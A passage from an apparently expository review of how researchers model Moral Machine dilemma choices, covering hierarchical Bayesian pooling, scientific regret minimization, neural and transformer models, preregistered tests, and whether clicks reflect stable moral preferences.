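The real calculation follows the same principle as this example. It is harder because logistic choices don't give a normally distributed estimate and the model has to estimate the group's mean and variance at the same time. The visitor from earlier saves the larger group in all 14 of her dilemmas, where the two groups differ only by one extra person. Based on her answers alone, the best weight for an extra person is infinite. With a group mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25, it is about 1.59.

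### The priors

For the covariance matrix, Kim and colleagues use an LKJ prior, named after the statisticians Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, with its parameter η set to 2. This is a distribution over *correlation* matrices, whose diagonal entries are all 1. A covariance matrix also needs a standard deviation for each feature:

Σ = S·R·S,

where R is the correlation matrix and S is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations. These need a prior of their own, which Kim and colleagues do not state. Taken literally, their formula would fix every variance at 1. In the pooling example, that would change the estimate from 1.4 to 2.0, so the missing prior could make a considerable difference to individual results.

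The LKJ prior gives a correlation matrix a probability density proportional to its determinant raised to the power η − 1. With η = 2, this favours weak correlations. With 18 features, each correlation has a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of about 0.22. It would therefore take a good deal of evidence to infer a correlation as strong as the 0.8 in the example.

The prior for the group norm is normal, with a mean of zero and the same covariance matrix Σ that describes differences between people. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary respondent whose weights are all zero, so it matters little in large samples. If the researchers knew everyone's weights exactly, the estimated norm would be N/(N + 1) times the average of N people's weights, which is 80% of that average with four people and 99% with 99.

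### Ninety-nine Danes

As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 choices made by 99 randomly chosen respondents from Denmark. They plot the Danish group norm, the covariance matrix and the weights of three people, which differ noticeably from person to person.

The model has 1,971 unknowns, more than the number of choices: 18 weights for each of the 99 people (1,782 in total), plus 18 means, 18 variances and 153 correlations for the group. It can estimate them only because the priors and the shared distribution tie them together, so the covariance matrix in particular should be read with caution. The Danish example also includes no check on whether the estimates are right.

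### Predicting the last five answers

The main test does contain such a check. Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session and kept the first 13 choices of each. They then drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

| Model | Features | Whose weights | How people inform each other |
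|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | characters and circumstances | one set for everyone | all answers go into one estimate |
| Shared abstract weights | 18 abstract features | one set for everyone | all answers go into one estimate |
| Separate weights | 18 abstract features | one set per person | they don't |
| Hierarchical model | 18 abstract features | one set per person | through the group norm and covariances |

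The two models with shared weights differ only in their features, so comparing them isolates the benefit of abstract features. Comparing the hierarchical model to the shared-weight model with abstract features shows the benefit of giving each person their own weights, and comparing it to the model that estimates each person's weights separately shows the benefit of using information from the group.

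The hierarchical model and both models with shared weights became more accurate as the sample grew. The model with separate weights did not, because it estimates each person's weights from that person's answers alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that abstraction, individual weights and the group structure each contribute to accuracy. They show the accuracies in a graph and give no percentages in the text.

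Only the hierarchical model has a covariance matrix, so its advantage over the others could come partly from the correlations between weights. A hierarchical model with all correlations set to zero would have separated this effect from the benefit of estimating people's weights together. The smallest samples also provide few choices to predict. With four people there are only 20, so a single choice changes the accuracy by five percentage points, while with 128 people there are 640.

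Separate models can predict poorly even when each person has made many choices. The more recent *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* fitted a logistic model to each of 200 Moral Machine respondents, using only the 20 character counts. These respondents had made 69 comparisons each on average, several times as many as a typical visitor, but the models predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices correctly.

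Their probabilities were even worse. *Log loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. The separate models scored 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They often gave a high probability to the wrong choice, as one would expect from weights that are too large because they fit a few answers too closely.

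Making the models more flexible did not help. Adding squared terms for each character count lowered accuracy to 58.6%, raised log loss to 2.024, and improved the fit for only one of the 200 people. Adding terms for pairs of characters did about as badly. Pooling is designed to prevent this kind of overfitting, but the study did not try a hierarchical model on the same people, so it is unclear how much pooling would reduce the error. Some of the error may come from leaving out legality and the other circumstances, which pooling would not fix.

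### Slow answers

The site also records how long visitors take to answer, which gives another way to check the model. A visitor who finds two alternatives almost equally good should take longer to choose. Kim and colleagues took 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States and discarded any that took longer than two minutes, since people could leave the page and come back. They estimated each respondent's weights and defined the model's certainty about a judgment as |p − 0.5|, where p is the estimated probability of swerving. Respondents took longer on average when certainty was low.

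The model did not use the response times, so the fitting did not force this pattern to appear. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model can predict how difficult a dilemma is. But the number of characters could also explain the pattern, since a dilemma with many different characters takes longer to read and may also be harder to predict. Kim and colleagues do not report controlling for the number of characters, or checking whether a simpler model with shared weights would produce the same pattern.

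Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018) later modelled choices and response times together in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*. They assume that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each alternative. The weighted features determine how fast the evidence drifts towards one threshold or the other. They fitted the model to 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents and report that it predicts both choices and response times.

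In the simplest model of this kind, where the evidence starts halfway between the thresholds, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logistic choice model. If U is the utility difference, the average decision time is proportional to

tanh(U/2)/(U/2).

This equals 1 when the two alternatives are tied. It falls to 0.76 when U = 2, where the person chooses the better alternative 88% of the time, and to 0.48 when U = 4, where she does so 98% of the time. A quick answer therefore suggests a large utility difference, which a click alone can't reveal. This extra information could be valuable when each person answers so few questions. *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, Richard Kim's 2018 master's thesis, treats response times as a third way to learn people's values quickly, alongside abstraction and the relation between individuals and society.

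### One bell curve or several camps

The hierarchical model assumes that the weights in a group follow a single bell curve, with most people near the norm. This would be a poor description of a group split into camps.

Suppose that half of a group gives social status a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, so it implies that many people have weights near 0, when nobody does. If a visitor's own answers suggest a weight of 1.0 with a variance of 1.0, the bell curve lowers her estimate to 0.8. A model with two camps would instead give her a 98% probability of belonging to the first camp and raise her expected weight to 1.93.

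There is some evidence of such divisions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, mainly study AI systems, but they also fitted a *mixture model* to human choices from the Moral Machine. They used dilemmas with one character on each side and 50 combinations of character and crossing signal. Their model contains several rankings of these combinations. For each comparison, it first picks a ranking at random, with fixed probabilities, and then a choice according to

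P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α)/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))),

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the scores of the two combinations in that ranking and α is the probability of simply tossing a coin.

The human choices produced three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the comparisons, places children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. The second, with 26%, ranks law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third, with the remaining 15%, has no such simple description. Averaging all the choices would hide the second ranking almost completely.

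The 26% for the status-first ranking is a share of comparisons, not necessarily of people, because the model assigns a ranking to each comparison separately and ignores who made it. The same result could arise if a quarter of visitors always followed that ranking, or if every visitor followed it a quarter of the time. Chawla and colleagues also compare their mixture with a single ranking, not with a bell curve of individual differences. Several rankings can approximate a wide bell curve quite well, so the result shows that one ranking is too few, but not that visitors fall into separate camps. A mixture that assigned each visitor to a camp, and let weights vary within it, would test for camps more directly.

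### Countries as groups

A hierarchical model also requires someone to decide who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues allow a group to be a country, a culture or a region, and they infer a visitor's country from the visitor's approximate location. Their prediction test put everyone in a sample into a single group, so it does not show that countries are a good choice. But *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) cites them as finding that grouping people by country improves accuracy. Testing this would require comparing country groups with one worldwide group, and ideally with groups based on age or politics.

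Later studies have often handled countries more simply, fitting one set of weights to all the answers from each country. *Proportional Aggregation* does this for 197 countries with more than 100 responses each. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, each country then casts a single vote for the alternative with the higher utility, so an almost evenly divided country counts as much as a nearly unanimous one.

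This approach pools people completely within a country and not at all between countries. As a result, disagreements within a country disappear, and a country with little more than 100 responses, equivalent to about eight people playing one session each, gets weights that depend heavily on who those people happened to be. A natural solution, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention, is to add another layer in which the group norms come from a distribution shared by all of humanity. Estimates for countries with few responses would then draw on data from the rest of the world, while estimates for countries with many responses would still depend mostly on their own data.

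### People far from the norm

Even when the bell curve is correct, pooling does not help everyone. In the example with a group mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25, the pooled estimate is 80% group mean and 20% the person's own estimate. This reduces the expected squared error from 1.0 to 0.04 for someone whose true weight is 1.0, but increases it from 1.0 to 2.6 for someone whose true weight is 3.0, because her pooled estimate will be about 1.4 on average.

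Pooling improves the estimate for anyone whose true weight is within about 1.2 of the norm, which includes nearly 99% of a normally distributed group with this variance. The average error falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The remaining 1% or so of people disagree most with their group, and the model estimates their weights as closer to the norm than they really are. More answers from them would reduce this problem, as would a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, which gives extreme weights more probability and so pulls them toward the norm less.

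Pooling also can't recover a consideration that is missing from the features. If many visitors care about something none of the 18 abstract features captures, more visitors only make the estimates of the wrong weights more precise. Kim and colleagues chose their features by hand and suggest that a future model could learn the features from the choices as well.

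## Using prediction errors to find missing moral principles

A model's worst predictions are an obvious place to look for a missing feature. If a model predicts that visitors will sacrifice a pregnant woman to save a cat, and most of them save the woman, people must care about something the model leaves out. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) turned this idea into a procedure in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* and tried it on the Moral Machine data. They developed it further in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, which gives the procedure its name.

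Scientific regret minimization compares the predictions of a weighted sum of features, which a researcher can read, with those of a neural network, which can combine the features in almost any way, but in ways that are hard to see. The researcher looks for dilemmas where the predictions differ, works out what those dilemmas have in common, and adds it to the weighted sum as a new feature. The researcher repeats this until both models predict about equally well. Testing every combination of features instead would be impractical, since there are more than 11,000 three-way combinations alone.

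### Why the largest errors mislead

The unusual step is to compare the weighted sum with another model and not with the data. Suppose that f(x) is people's true tendency to choose one side in dilemma *x*, and that the data show y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ². If the weighted sum predicts g(x), its expected squared error is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The first term on the right comes from the model's real mistakes and the second from noise. (The cross term, 2ε(f − g), averages to zero because the noise is unrelated to the dilemma.) A researcher who looks only at the largest errors will mostly find dilemmas where the noise is large, and this problem gets worse as the number of dilemmas grows. With normal noise, the largest deviation is typically about 2.7 standard deviations among 100 dilemmas and about 5 among a million.

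Now replace the data with the network's prediction f̂(x):

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²].

This expression has no noise term, but it includes the network's errors. The network's predictions are a better guide than the raw data when the last expectation is smaller than σ². That should eventually happen, because the network's errors shrink as it trains on more data, but more data doesn't reduce the noise in each dilemma.

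The three researchers tested this in a simulation where they knew the true curve, a polynomial. They drew noisy points from it, fitted a straight line as the simple model, and trained a neural network on the same points. Once the network's error fell below the noise, the differences between the line and the network matched the line's true errors better than the differences between the line and the data did.

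Nobody knows f for the Moral Machine, so the researchers can't check the condition there. Instead, they trust the network once it predicts held-out choices better than the weighted sum. This requirement is weaker, because meeting it shows that the network's mistakes are smaller than the weighted sum's but not that they are smaller than the noise. The comparison also can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

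### The answers of 649 visitors

The largest raw error is for a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 answers let the car kill the four people. The weighted sum predicted 11.5% and the network predicted 16.8%.

The researchers then found 45 dilemmas, including this one, that had people from the same few character types in the car's path, an equal number of pets on the other side, no crossing signal and at least 50 answers. In each of the other 44, between 11.3% and 25.5% of answers were to kill the people. So the weighted sum's prediction for the first dilemma was probably right, and the data for it were probably wrong.

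*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* calls this noise, but it can't be ordinary sampling noise. If 17% of people would kill the humans, the share among 649 independent visitors would typically be within a couple of percentage points of that. A recording fault, or one person answering the same dilemma hundreds of times, seems more likely, although the researchers do not investigate the cause. Their later lists of raw errors include a dilemma with 1,124 answers and a share of 0.0%, where the network predicted 44.2%. The equation's normally distributed noise therefore describes the worst cases poorly. The practical advice still holds, because one strange record has little effect on a network that learns from many similar dilemmas.

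Noise can also exaggerate a real mistake. In the dilemma with the second-largest raw error, a pregnant woman and an elderly woman are crossing illegally in the car's path, and a dog and a cat are crossing legally. Respondents chose to kill the women in only 5.1% of 924 answers, while the weighted sum predicted 59.1%. The network predicted 25.8%, which is within the range of 14.7% to 35.8% in twelve similar dilemmas. The weighted sum's prediction was too high, but by less than the raw error.

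The dilemma with 649 answers still had the largest raw error after every later round of improvements. A researcher who kept trying to fix the largest raw error would have been stuck on it.

### From two rules to 211 weights

*Scaling up* uses the 15,226,477 choices in which both groups were pedestrians. Its basic model gives each side the value

v = Σᵢ uᵢlᵢ + Σₘ λₘfₘ,

where the first sum is the usual one over characters and their weights, fₘ is 1 if principle *m* applies to the side and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the weight of that principle. Choice probabilities follow the logistic model.

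The researchers started with two principles. A side loses value if saving it requires the car to swerve, and also if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. They call the model that uses only these principles "deontological", after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Their "utilitarian" model uses only the characters on each side, and their "hybrid" model uses both the principles and the characters.

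They trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. They split the data by dilemma rather than by answer, so none of the test dilemmas appeared in the training data. The table also gives the AUC, which is the probability that a model correctly ranks a random pair of choices, one in which the left group dies and one in which it survives. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | What it adds | Held-out accuracy | AUC |
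|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Summed values only | a weight for each of 20 character types | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Both | rules and values together | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Round 1 | six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Round 2 | finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Round 3 | two-way combinations of contrast, signal and swerving | 76.4% | 0.829 |
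| Round 4 | three-way combinations of the same | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | any combination it can learn | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Ceiling (not held out) | the most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The 2019 paper, which used 12.5 million choices, also tested a model that gives every character the same weight. That model predicted only 57.1% of choices correctly, since most dilemmas have equal numbers of characters on both sides. The network predicted better than the weighted sums only when it was trained on at least about 100,000 choices.

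Round 1 began with dilemmas like one from Agrawal and colleagues, in which the car must hit either a pregnant woman crossing illegally in its path or a cat crossing legally in the other lane. In the data, 77.9% of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, and the weighted sum predicted 41.1%. The weighted sum's prediction was too low because it penalized saving her twice, for swerving and for her illegal crossing, and together these penalties outweighed the extra value it gave a pregnant woman over a cat. The researchers therefore added a principle that favours humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals.

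Age produced a similar pattern. When the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy, 11.3% of visitors saved the man, but the weighted sum predicted 41.7%. The site's program builds its dilemmas from six contrasts, including humans against animals and old against young, so the researchers added all six to the model. Visitors never saw a list of these contrasts, but their answers suggest that they noticed them.

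In a plain weighted sum, the gap between five girls and five elderly women is five times the gap between one girl and one elderly woman. An on-off principle adds the same amount in both cases, so it can represent someone who reacts mainly to one group being younger.

Adding these principles also changes what the other weights mean. The weights in the earlier example, such as 1.291 for a girl, come from a comparison model in the same paper that has no such principles. That model gives a man a weight of 0.692 and a dog 0.152, while the final model gives them 0.339 and 0.333. The final model captures the priority of humans in a separate principle about humans and animals, which has a weight of 1.034, so the nearly equal weights don't mean that people value dogs as much as men.

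The researchers used the comparison model to try to automate the search. It started with the hybrid's features and their two-way and three-way combinations, 1,562 in all, and repeatedly discarded those whose weights could plausibly be zero. After 14 rounds it had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%, still lower than the weighted sum's accuracy after one round of adding contrasts by hand. The researchers estimate that building those contrasts from the raw features would require combining at least twenty features at a time.

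They describe their final model as entirely interpretable, but it has 211 weights (the original 22 plus nine for each of 21 contrasts), and some are redundant, like the total number of characters in the encoding by Noothigattu and colleagues. For humans against animals, there is a general weight of 1.034, one of 0.828 for when the car is heading for the humans, and one of −0.207 for when it is heading for the animals. The car always heads for one or the other, so the general weight could be added to each of the other two and dropped. A reader can still work out the model's prediction for any dilemma, but shouldn't read much into a single weight.

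### Why 80.4% is not a real ceiling

The ceiling of 80.4% comes from a lookup table that records the share of visitors who chose each side of each dilemma and predicts the more popular choice. The table is tested on the same answers used to build it, whereas every other model in the comparison was tested on dilemmas it hadn't seen.

This overstates the table's accuracy. If only one visitor answered a dilemma, the table is right about it 100% of the time. If people are evenly split on a dilemma, no method can predict new answers with better than 50% accuracy. But with two answers, the table would still score 75% on average, because the two visitors would agree half the time. With 100 answers it would score about 54%. The best possible accuracy on new answers is therefore lower than 80.4%, and the network's true gap from that ceiling is smaller than 3.6 points. The published figures do not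 show how much smaller.

The limit also applies only to models that make the same prediction for everyone. Two visitors can disagree about a dilemma for reasons that show up in their other answers, so a model that uses those answers, such as the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues, could in principle exceed the limit.

### Testing three effects on new people

With so much data and so many rounds of searching, some of the patterns could be accidents. The researchers therefore picked three and tested them in preregistered experiments, recording their predictions publicly before collecting the answers. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon's marketplace for small tasks. Each person judged 28 dilemmas. Fourteen tested the predictions, nine involved passengers and were there for variety, and five checked whether people were paying attention by letting them save or kill everybody.

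Once the model included the principle favouring humans over animals, it began to overestimate how often people save a criminal over a dog. In the original data, people did so only 37% to 56% of the time, depending on the signal and the car's path. They saved a homeless person, an elderly man or an ordinary man over a dog 61% to 85% of the time.

The experiment repeated these comparisons, and all 18 came out as predicted. Participants saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the other people. Most (63% to 78%) still saved the criminal, and they did so more often than the site's visitors had. The researchers interpret the result as dehumanization, meaning that people do not give criminals the priority they usually give humans.

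The experiment alone can't establish that interpretation, because a model that treats criminals as human but gives them a very low weight would also predict that people save them from dogs less often. The evidence for exclusion comes from the modelling, where a low weight for criminals was not enough and the researchers had to add a separate principle for dilemmas that pit criminals against animals.

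**Children crossing illegally.** In one dilemma, a boy is crossing illegally in the car's path and an elderly man is crossing legally. In the original data, 64% of answers saved the boy. Adding an ordinary man to each side should change nothing under a weighted sum, because he adds the same amount to both, but the share fell to 52%. Across the four versions in which the child crossed illegally, the share saving the child fell by 11 to 13 points, compared with at most 2 points when the child crossed legally. The researchers suggest that people do not hold a child responsible for breaking the rule but do blame an adult who is with the child.

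Another possible explanation is that people count offenders, as in Kim and colleagues' encoding, so that two people crossing illegally lose more value than one. But then the second offender should also count against the elderly side when that side crosses illegally. There is almost no sign of this in the original data, although the child's side already wins about nine times out of ten in those cases, so there is less room for a change.

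The experiment supported this effect less clearly. The researchers predicted a difference in the four comparisons where the child crossed illegally and none in the other eight. Two of these predictions failed:

- with a girl crossing illegally in the car's path, the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.152);
- with a boy crossing legally in the car's path, there was a significant difference of 6 points where they expected none (p = 0.013).

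One false alarm among eight comparisons would not be surprising. The cases where the car was heading for the child are doubtful for another reason. If the adult's blame for crossing illegally caused the difference, it should mostly disappear when the child's side crosses legally. But the companion made almost as much difference with legal crossing (6 points for boys and 4 for girls) as with illegal crossing (7 and 5). When the car was heading for the elderly person, the differences fell from 6 and 8 points with illegal crossing to about 1 point with legal crossing.

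The supplement's table of these results lists the higher survival rates under "with adult", contradicting both the text and the original data. The headings are probably swapped. If they are correct, the experiment found a difference in the wrong direction, which the significance test alone would not reveal.

**The benefit of the doubt.** When there is no crossing signal, nobody knows whether the pedestrians are entitled to cross. In the original data, people treated this as halfway between legal and illegal crossing when the car was heading for a woman and could hit a man instead, but not when it was heading for the man. Without a signal, 51% of answers saved the woman, close to the 50% average of the legal and illegal cases, but only 19% saved the man, against an average of 39%. The same thing happened with fit and large people.

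All eight predictions held in the experiment. For example, 14% of participants saved a man in the car's path when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% when there was one. For a woman, the figures were 55% and 50%, and the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that people want to save the person they value more, and so interpret an unclear situation in that person's favour.

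Some of this asymmetry would appear even if people treated doubt the same way for everyone. Suppose the utility difference for saving a man without a signal is −1.45, which gives a probability of 19% in the logistic model. If legal crossing raises the difference by 1.5 and illegal crossing lowers it by 1.5, the probabilities become 51% and 5%. Their average is 28%, well above 19%, even though the utility difference without a signal is exactly halfway between the other two. For someone whose chance is 50% without a signal, the same shifts leave the average at 50%. The experiment compares percentages, so it can't separate the logistic curve's effect from a real difference in how people treat doubt. However, the logistic model also made errors in these dilemmas, which suggests that the curve isn't the whole explanation.

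### Other neural networks

The network in these studies is small, with three layers of 32 units. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ConjointNet*, report a higher accuracy of 78.9% on nearly the same pedestrian-only choices, compared with 71.9% for a linear model. Their network first learns to compress and reconstruct dilemmas, then predicts choices from the compressed versions.

That seven-point advantage probably exaggerates what a network can add. The linear model has exactly the same accuracy and AUC as the model that uses only summed values and ignores swerving and legality. A weighted sum that includes those two rules already reaches 75.6%. Zhang and colleagues also describe their split only as roughly 70/30 and don't say whether they kept all the answers to a dilemma on the same side. Some dilemmas have more than 10,000 answers. If these were on both sides of the split, the network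 could partly memorize the popular choice, as the lookup table does.

The way researchers encode a dilemma can also prevent a network from learning an interaction. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) encodes each dilemma as the differences between its two outcomes in 26 features. An adult who appears on both sides cancels out, so a child against an elderly person has the same encoding as a child and an adult against an elderly person and an adult. No network could learn the effect of the adult companion from these inputs.

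Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared a network with a hierarchical Bayesian model on simulated visitors. When the visitors' weights followed a skewed distribution, the network predicted better, even though it made the same prediction for everyone. The Bayesian model was given eight answers from each person and the true group average and covariances, but it assumed a normal distribution. The result shows that this assumption can make predictions less accurate. Because the visitors were simulated, it leaves open whether real visitors' weights are skewed. It also can't show that real visitors combine features in ways a weighted sum would miss, since the simulated ones chose by a weighted sum.

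Another approach is to start with a language model already trained on human choices, which could make scientific regret minimization possible in studies with too little data to train their own network. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They report that it also captured people's choices in the Moral Machine, which was not among those experiments. They demonstrated scientific regret minimization with Centaur in a study of product choices with fewer than 100 participants.

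The other bottleneck is the researcher, who has to look for patterns in the errors. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a second language model, which used the errors to rewrite the simple model. In the same product study, the best rewritten model fitted the choices about as well as Centaur after five rounds. Neither team tried this on the moral dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues saw an advantage in doing this step by hand, because a person can reject a feature that improves predictions but makes no psychological sense.

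### Looking inside a transformer

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, tried instead to make the network itself easier to inspect. They built a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with only 104,000 parameters. For each outcome, it receives 23 items, mostly character types, each coded by what it is, how many there are and which side it is on. They run each dilemma with the two outcomes in both orders and average the predictions, so that the order doesn't matter.

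The transformer predicted 77.1% of choices in dilemmas it had not seen, slightly more than the earlier network's 76.8%, but the two scores come from different tests. Goel and colleagues used 5.4 million choices by people who had filled in the site's survey, and do not mention excluding dilemmas with passengers. They also tested the model only on the 1.7 million dilemmas that occur once in their data. An age dilemma with one person on each side comes up thousands of times, so it would almost never be in this test set, while dilemmas with larger and more varied groups would be common. The earlier study's training and test sets were designed to have a similar mix of common and rare dilemmas.

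The researchers ran the transformer on 20,000 artificial dilemmas to estimate how much each character's presence changed its preference for a group, controlling for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability of saving a group by 12 percentage points and a baby in a stroller by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10, an elderly woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. Like an AMCE, these are averages over a particular set of dilemmas, so they do not mean that the transformer would save a cat over an elderly woman.

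They then looked for where the network handles each distinction. The distinction between criminals and others was associated mainly with the first of its two layers, and the one between humans and animals with the second. The scores are only about 0.013 each, and they measure how strongly the network's attention varies with its preferences. This correlation doesn't show that those parts cause the preferences.

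A further test did intervene in the network. The researchers extracted a weight for each character from the transformer and used a plain weighted sum to pick the better side of each dilemma. They then searched the second layer for the units most involved in computing this choice and found 45 of 256. Switching these off reduced the transformer's agreement with the weighted sum from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always picking the same side would give 77.7% agreement, so the 45 units account for about 8% of the transformer's advantage over that baseline. Switching off 45 random units had almost no effect, which suggests that the selected units do contribute but that most of the computation must happen elsewhere.

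### What a plain weighted sum gets wrong

The 92.1% is perhaps the more interesting number, because it is the share of dilemmas in which a transformer that was free to learn any interaction still made the same prediction as a simple sum of character weights. Similarly, in the accuracy table, a neural network is only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a weighted sum that includes swerving and legality.

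An average like this can hide large errors in particular kinds of dilemma, such as the one with the pregnant woman and the cat or those where an adult accompanies a child. Anyone who uses a plain weighted sum to decide new dilemmas therefore needs to know which kinds it gets wrong.

Better predictions do not make the model's verdicts fairer. The final model of *Scaling up* includes a principle against homeless people when the other side has no homeless people (−0.320), one against large people when the other side is fit (−0.293), and the one that denies criminals the usual priority over animals. It includes them because they help predict what visitors chose. The procedure cannot distinguish a moral principle from a prejudice that many visitors share. In some places, the law forbids a vehicle to consider some of the traits the model weighs.

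Goel and colleagues hope that locating a bias in a network will let researchers remove it there, for example by fixing the attention of the part most associated with criminals. They have not tested this. Switching off the 45 units they identified changed few verdicts, so removing a bias may require changing much more of the network.

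## Checking whether the answers express stable preferences

A fitted weight describes someone's moral view only if the question lets her express that view and she answers much the same way on another day and under slightly different wording. A weight against homeless people may therefore help to predict what visitors clicked even if they don't want cars to kill homeless people first. If a weight is supposed to describe a population, the respondents also have to resemble that population. Researchers have tested these conditions, though often with dilemmas that don't involve cars.

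### Letting people choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gives visitors no way to say that a car should ignore gender. To find out how much this matters, Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain, with 2,352 people passing the attention checks. Each question asked for a general policy, such as whether self-driving cars should kill children to save elderly people or the reverse. About half of the participants had only two answers to choose from, while the rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

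When people had to choose which side to save, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. Equal treatment, when offered as a third answer, was the most common choice on every factor except the number of lives. On gender, 87.7% chose to save women over men when they had to pick one, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could. On age, 77.3% chose equal treatment.

These figures can be used to roughly check the Moral Machine's own results. Suppose its visitors had the same views, and everyone who wanted equal treatment ignored age while playing. Even if the other 22.7% always saved the younger group, the AMCE for age would be only 0.227, less than half the 0.49 the site recorded. So unless the site's visitors held very different views, many people who would like a car to ignore age must favour the young when they have to choose. Differences between groups can't explain Bigman and Gray's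 own result, because they assigned people to the two versions at random.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who created the Moral Machine, replied in the same journal. *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* concedes that the site's visitors could not state a preference for equality, but objects to how Bigman and Gray worded that option. Their first two answers used the word "kill" and the third did not, although one could just as accurately describe the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, of 843 people, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. However,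 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also published new data from a page that visitors could open after a session. It had nine sliders, one for each factor, and the midpoint meant that both groups should count equally. A total of 585,531 visitors moved at least one slider. The most common position favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and legal over illegal crossers. It was the midpoint for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. Social status was the only factor with a clear mismatch between sliders and choices. Visitors' choices had favoured high-status characters, with an AMCE of 0.35, but the most common slider position was the midpoint.

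The site set each slider's starting position according to the visitor's earlier choices, so anyone who left a slider alone repeated the game's estimate. Awad and colleagues therefore also plotted the answers of only those who had moved each slider, and found the same pattern. But this group leaves out everyone who was happy with the estimate, and the starting position may still have influenced those who changed it.

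Both sides' evidence suggests that most people don't want a car to consider social status, even if their clicks imply otherwise. The weight against homeless people is therefore a poor guide to what visitors would endorse. Age is harder to settle. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat them equally" doesn't tell a car what to do, so they replaced it with three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants chose the impartial rule 90% of the time between a man and a woman, 74% between a doctor and a homeless person, and only 41% between a child and an elderly person. The sample is small, but most participants preferred to save the child even when they had an impartial option.

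Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules, at 76%. Someone who follows that rule ignores the victims' personal characteristics, so a fitted model can represent that person's choices only if its features include whether the car swerves.

### Views that no single dilemma can reveal

Some moral views concern a whole policy, so adding an option to each dilemma doesn't capture them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a car's rule to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. Her preference in one crash depends on what the car does in all the others.

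Suppose a respondent wants men and women to die equally often overall. Asked to choose between one man and one woman, she could reasonably give either answer. If she alternates, a fitted model will give gender a weight near zero, as it would for someone who doesn't care about gender. But if men crossed illegally more often and a car therefore killed more of them, only the first person would object. Flanigan and Si show that a researcher cannot detect the strongest views of this kind from answers to separate dilemmas, even when the researcher suspects that they exist.

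They also distinguish two reasons for being unable to choose. A person may be *indifferent*, as when deciding whether a car should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or *conflicted*, as when deciding between her mother and a thousand strangers. In a random utility model, both look like a utility gap near zero. But a small change should settle a real tie, whereas adding one more stranger is unlikely to make the conflicted person's choice easy.

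### Asking the same question again

A visitor who plays one session rarely sees the same dilemma twice, so the Moral Machine data contain little evidence about whether people repeat their answers. The most detailed evidence concerns kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and number of dependents.

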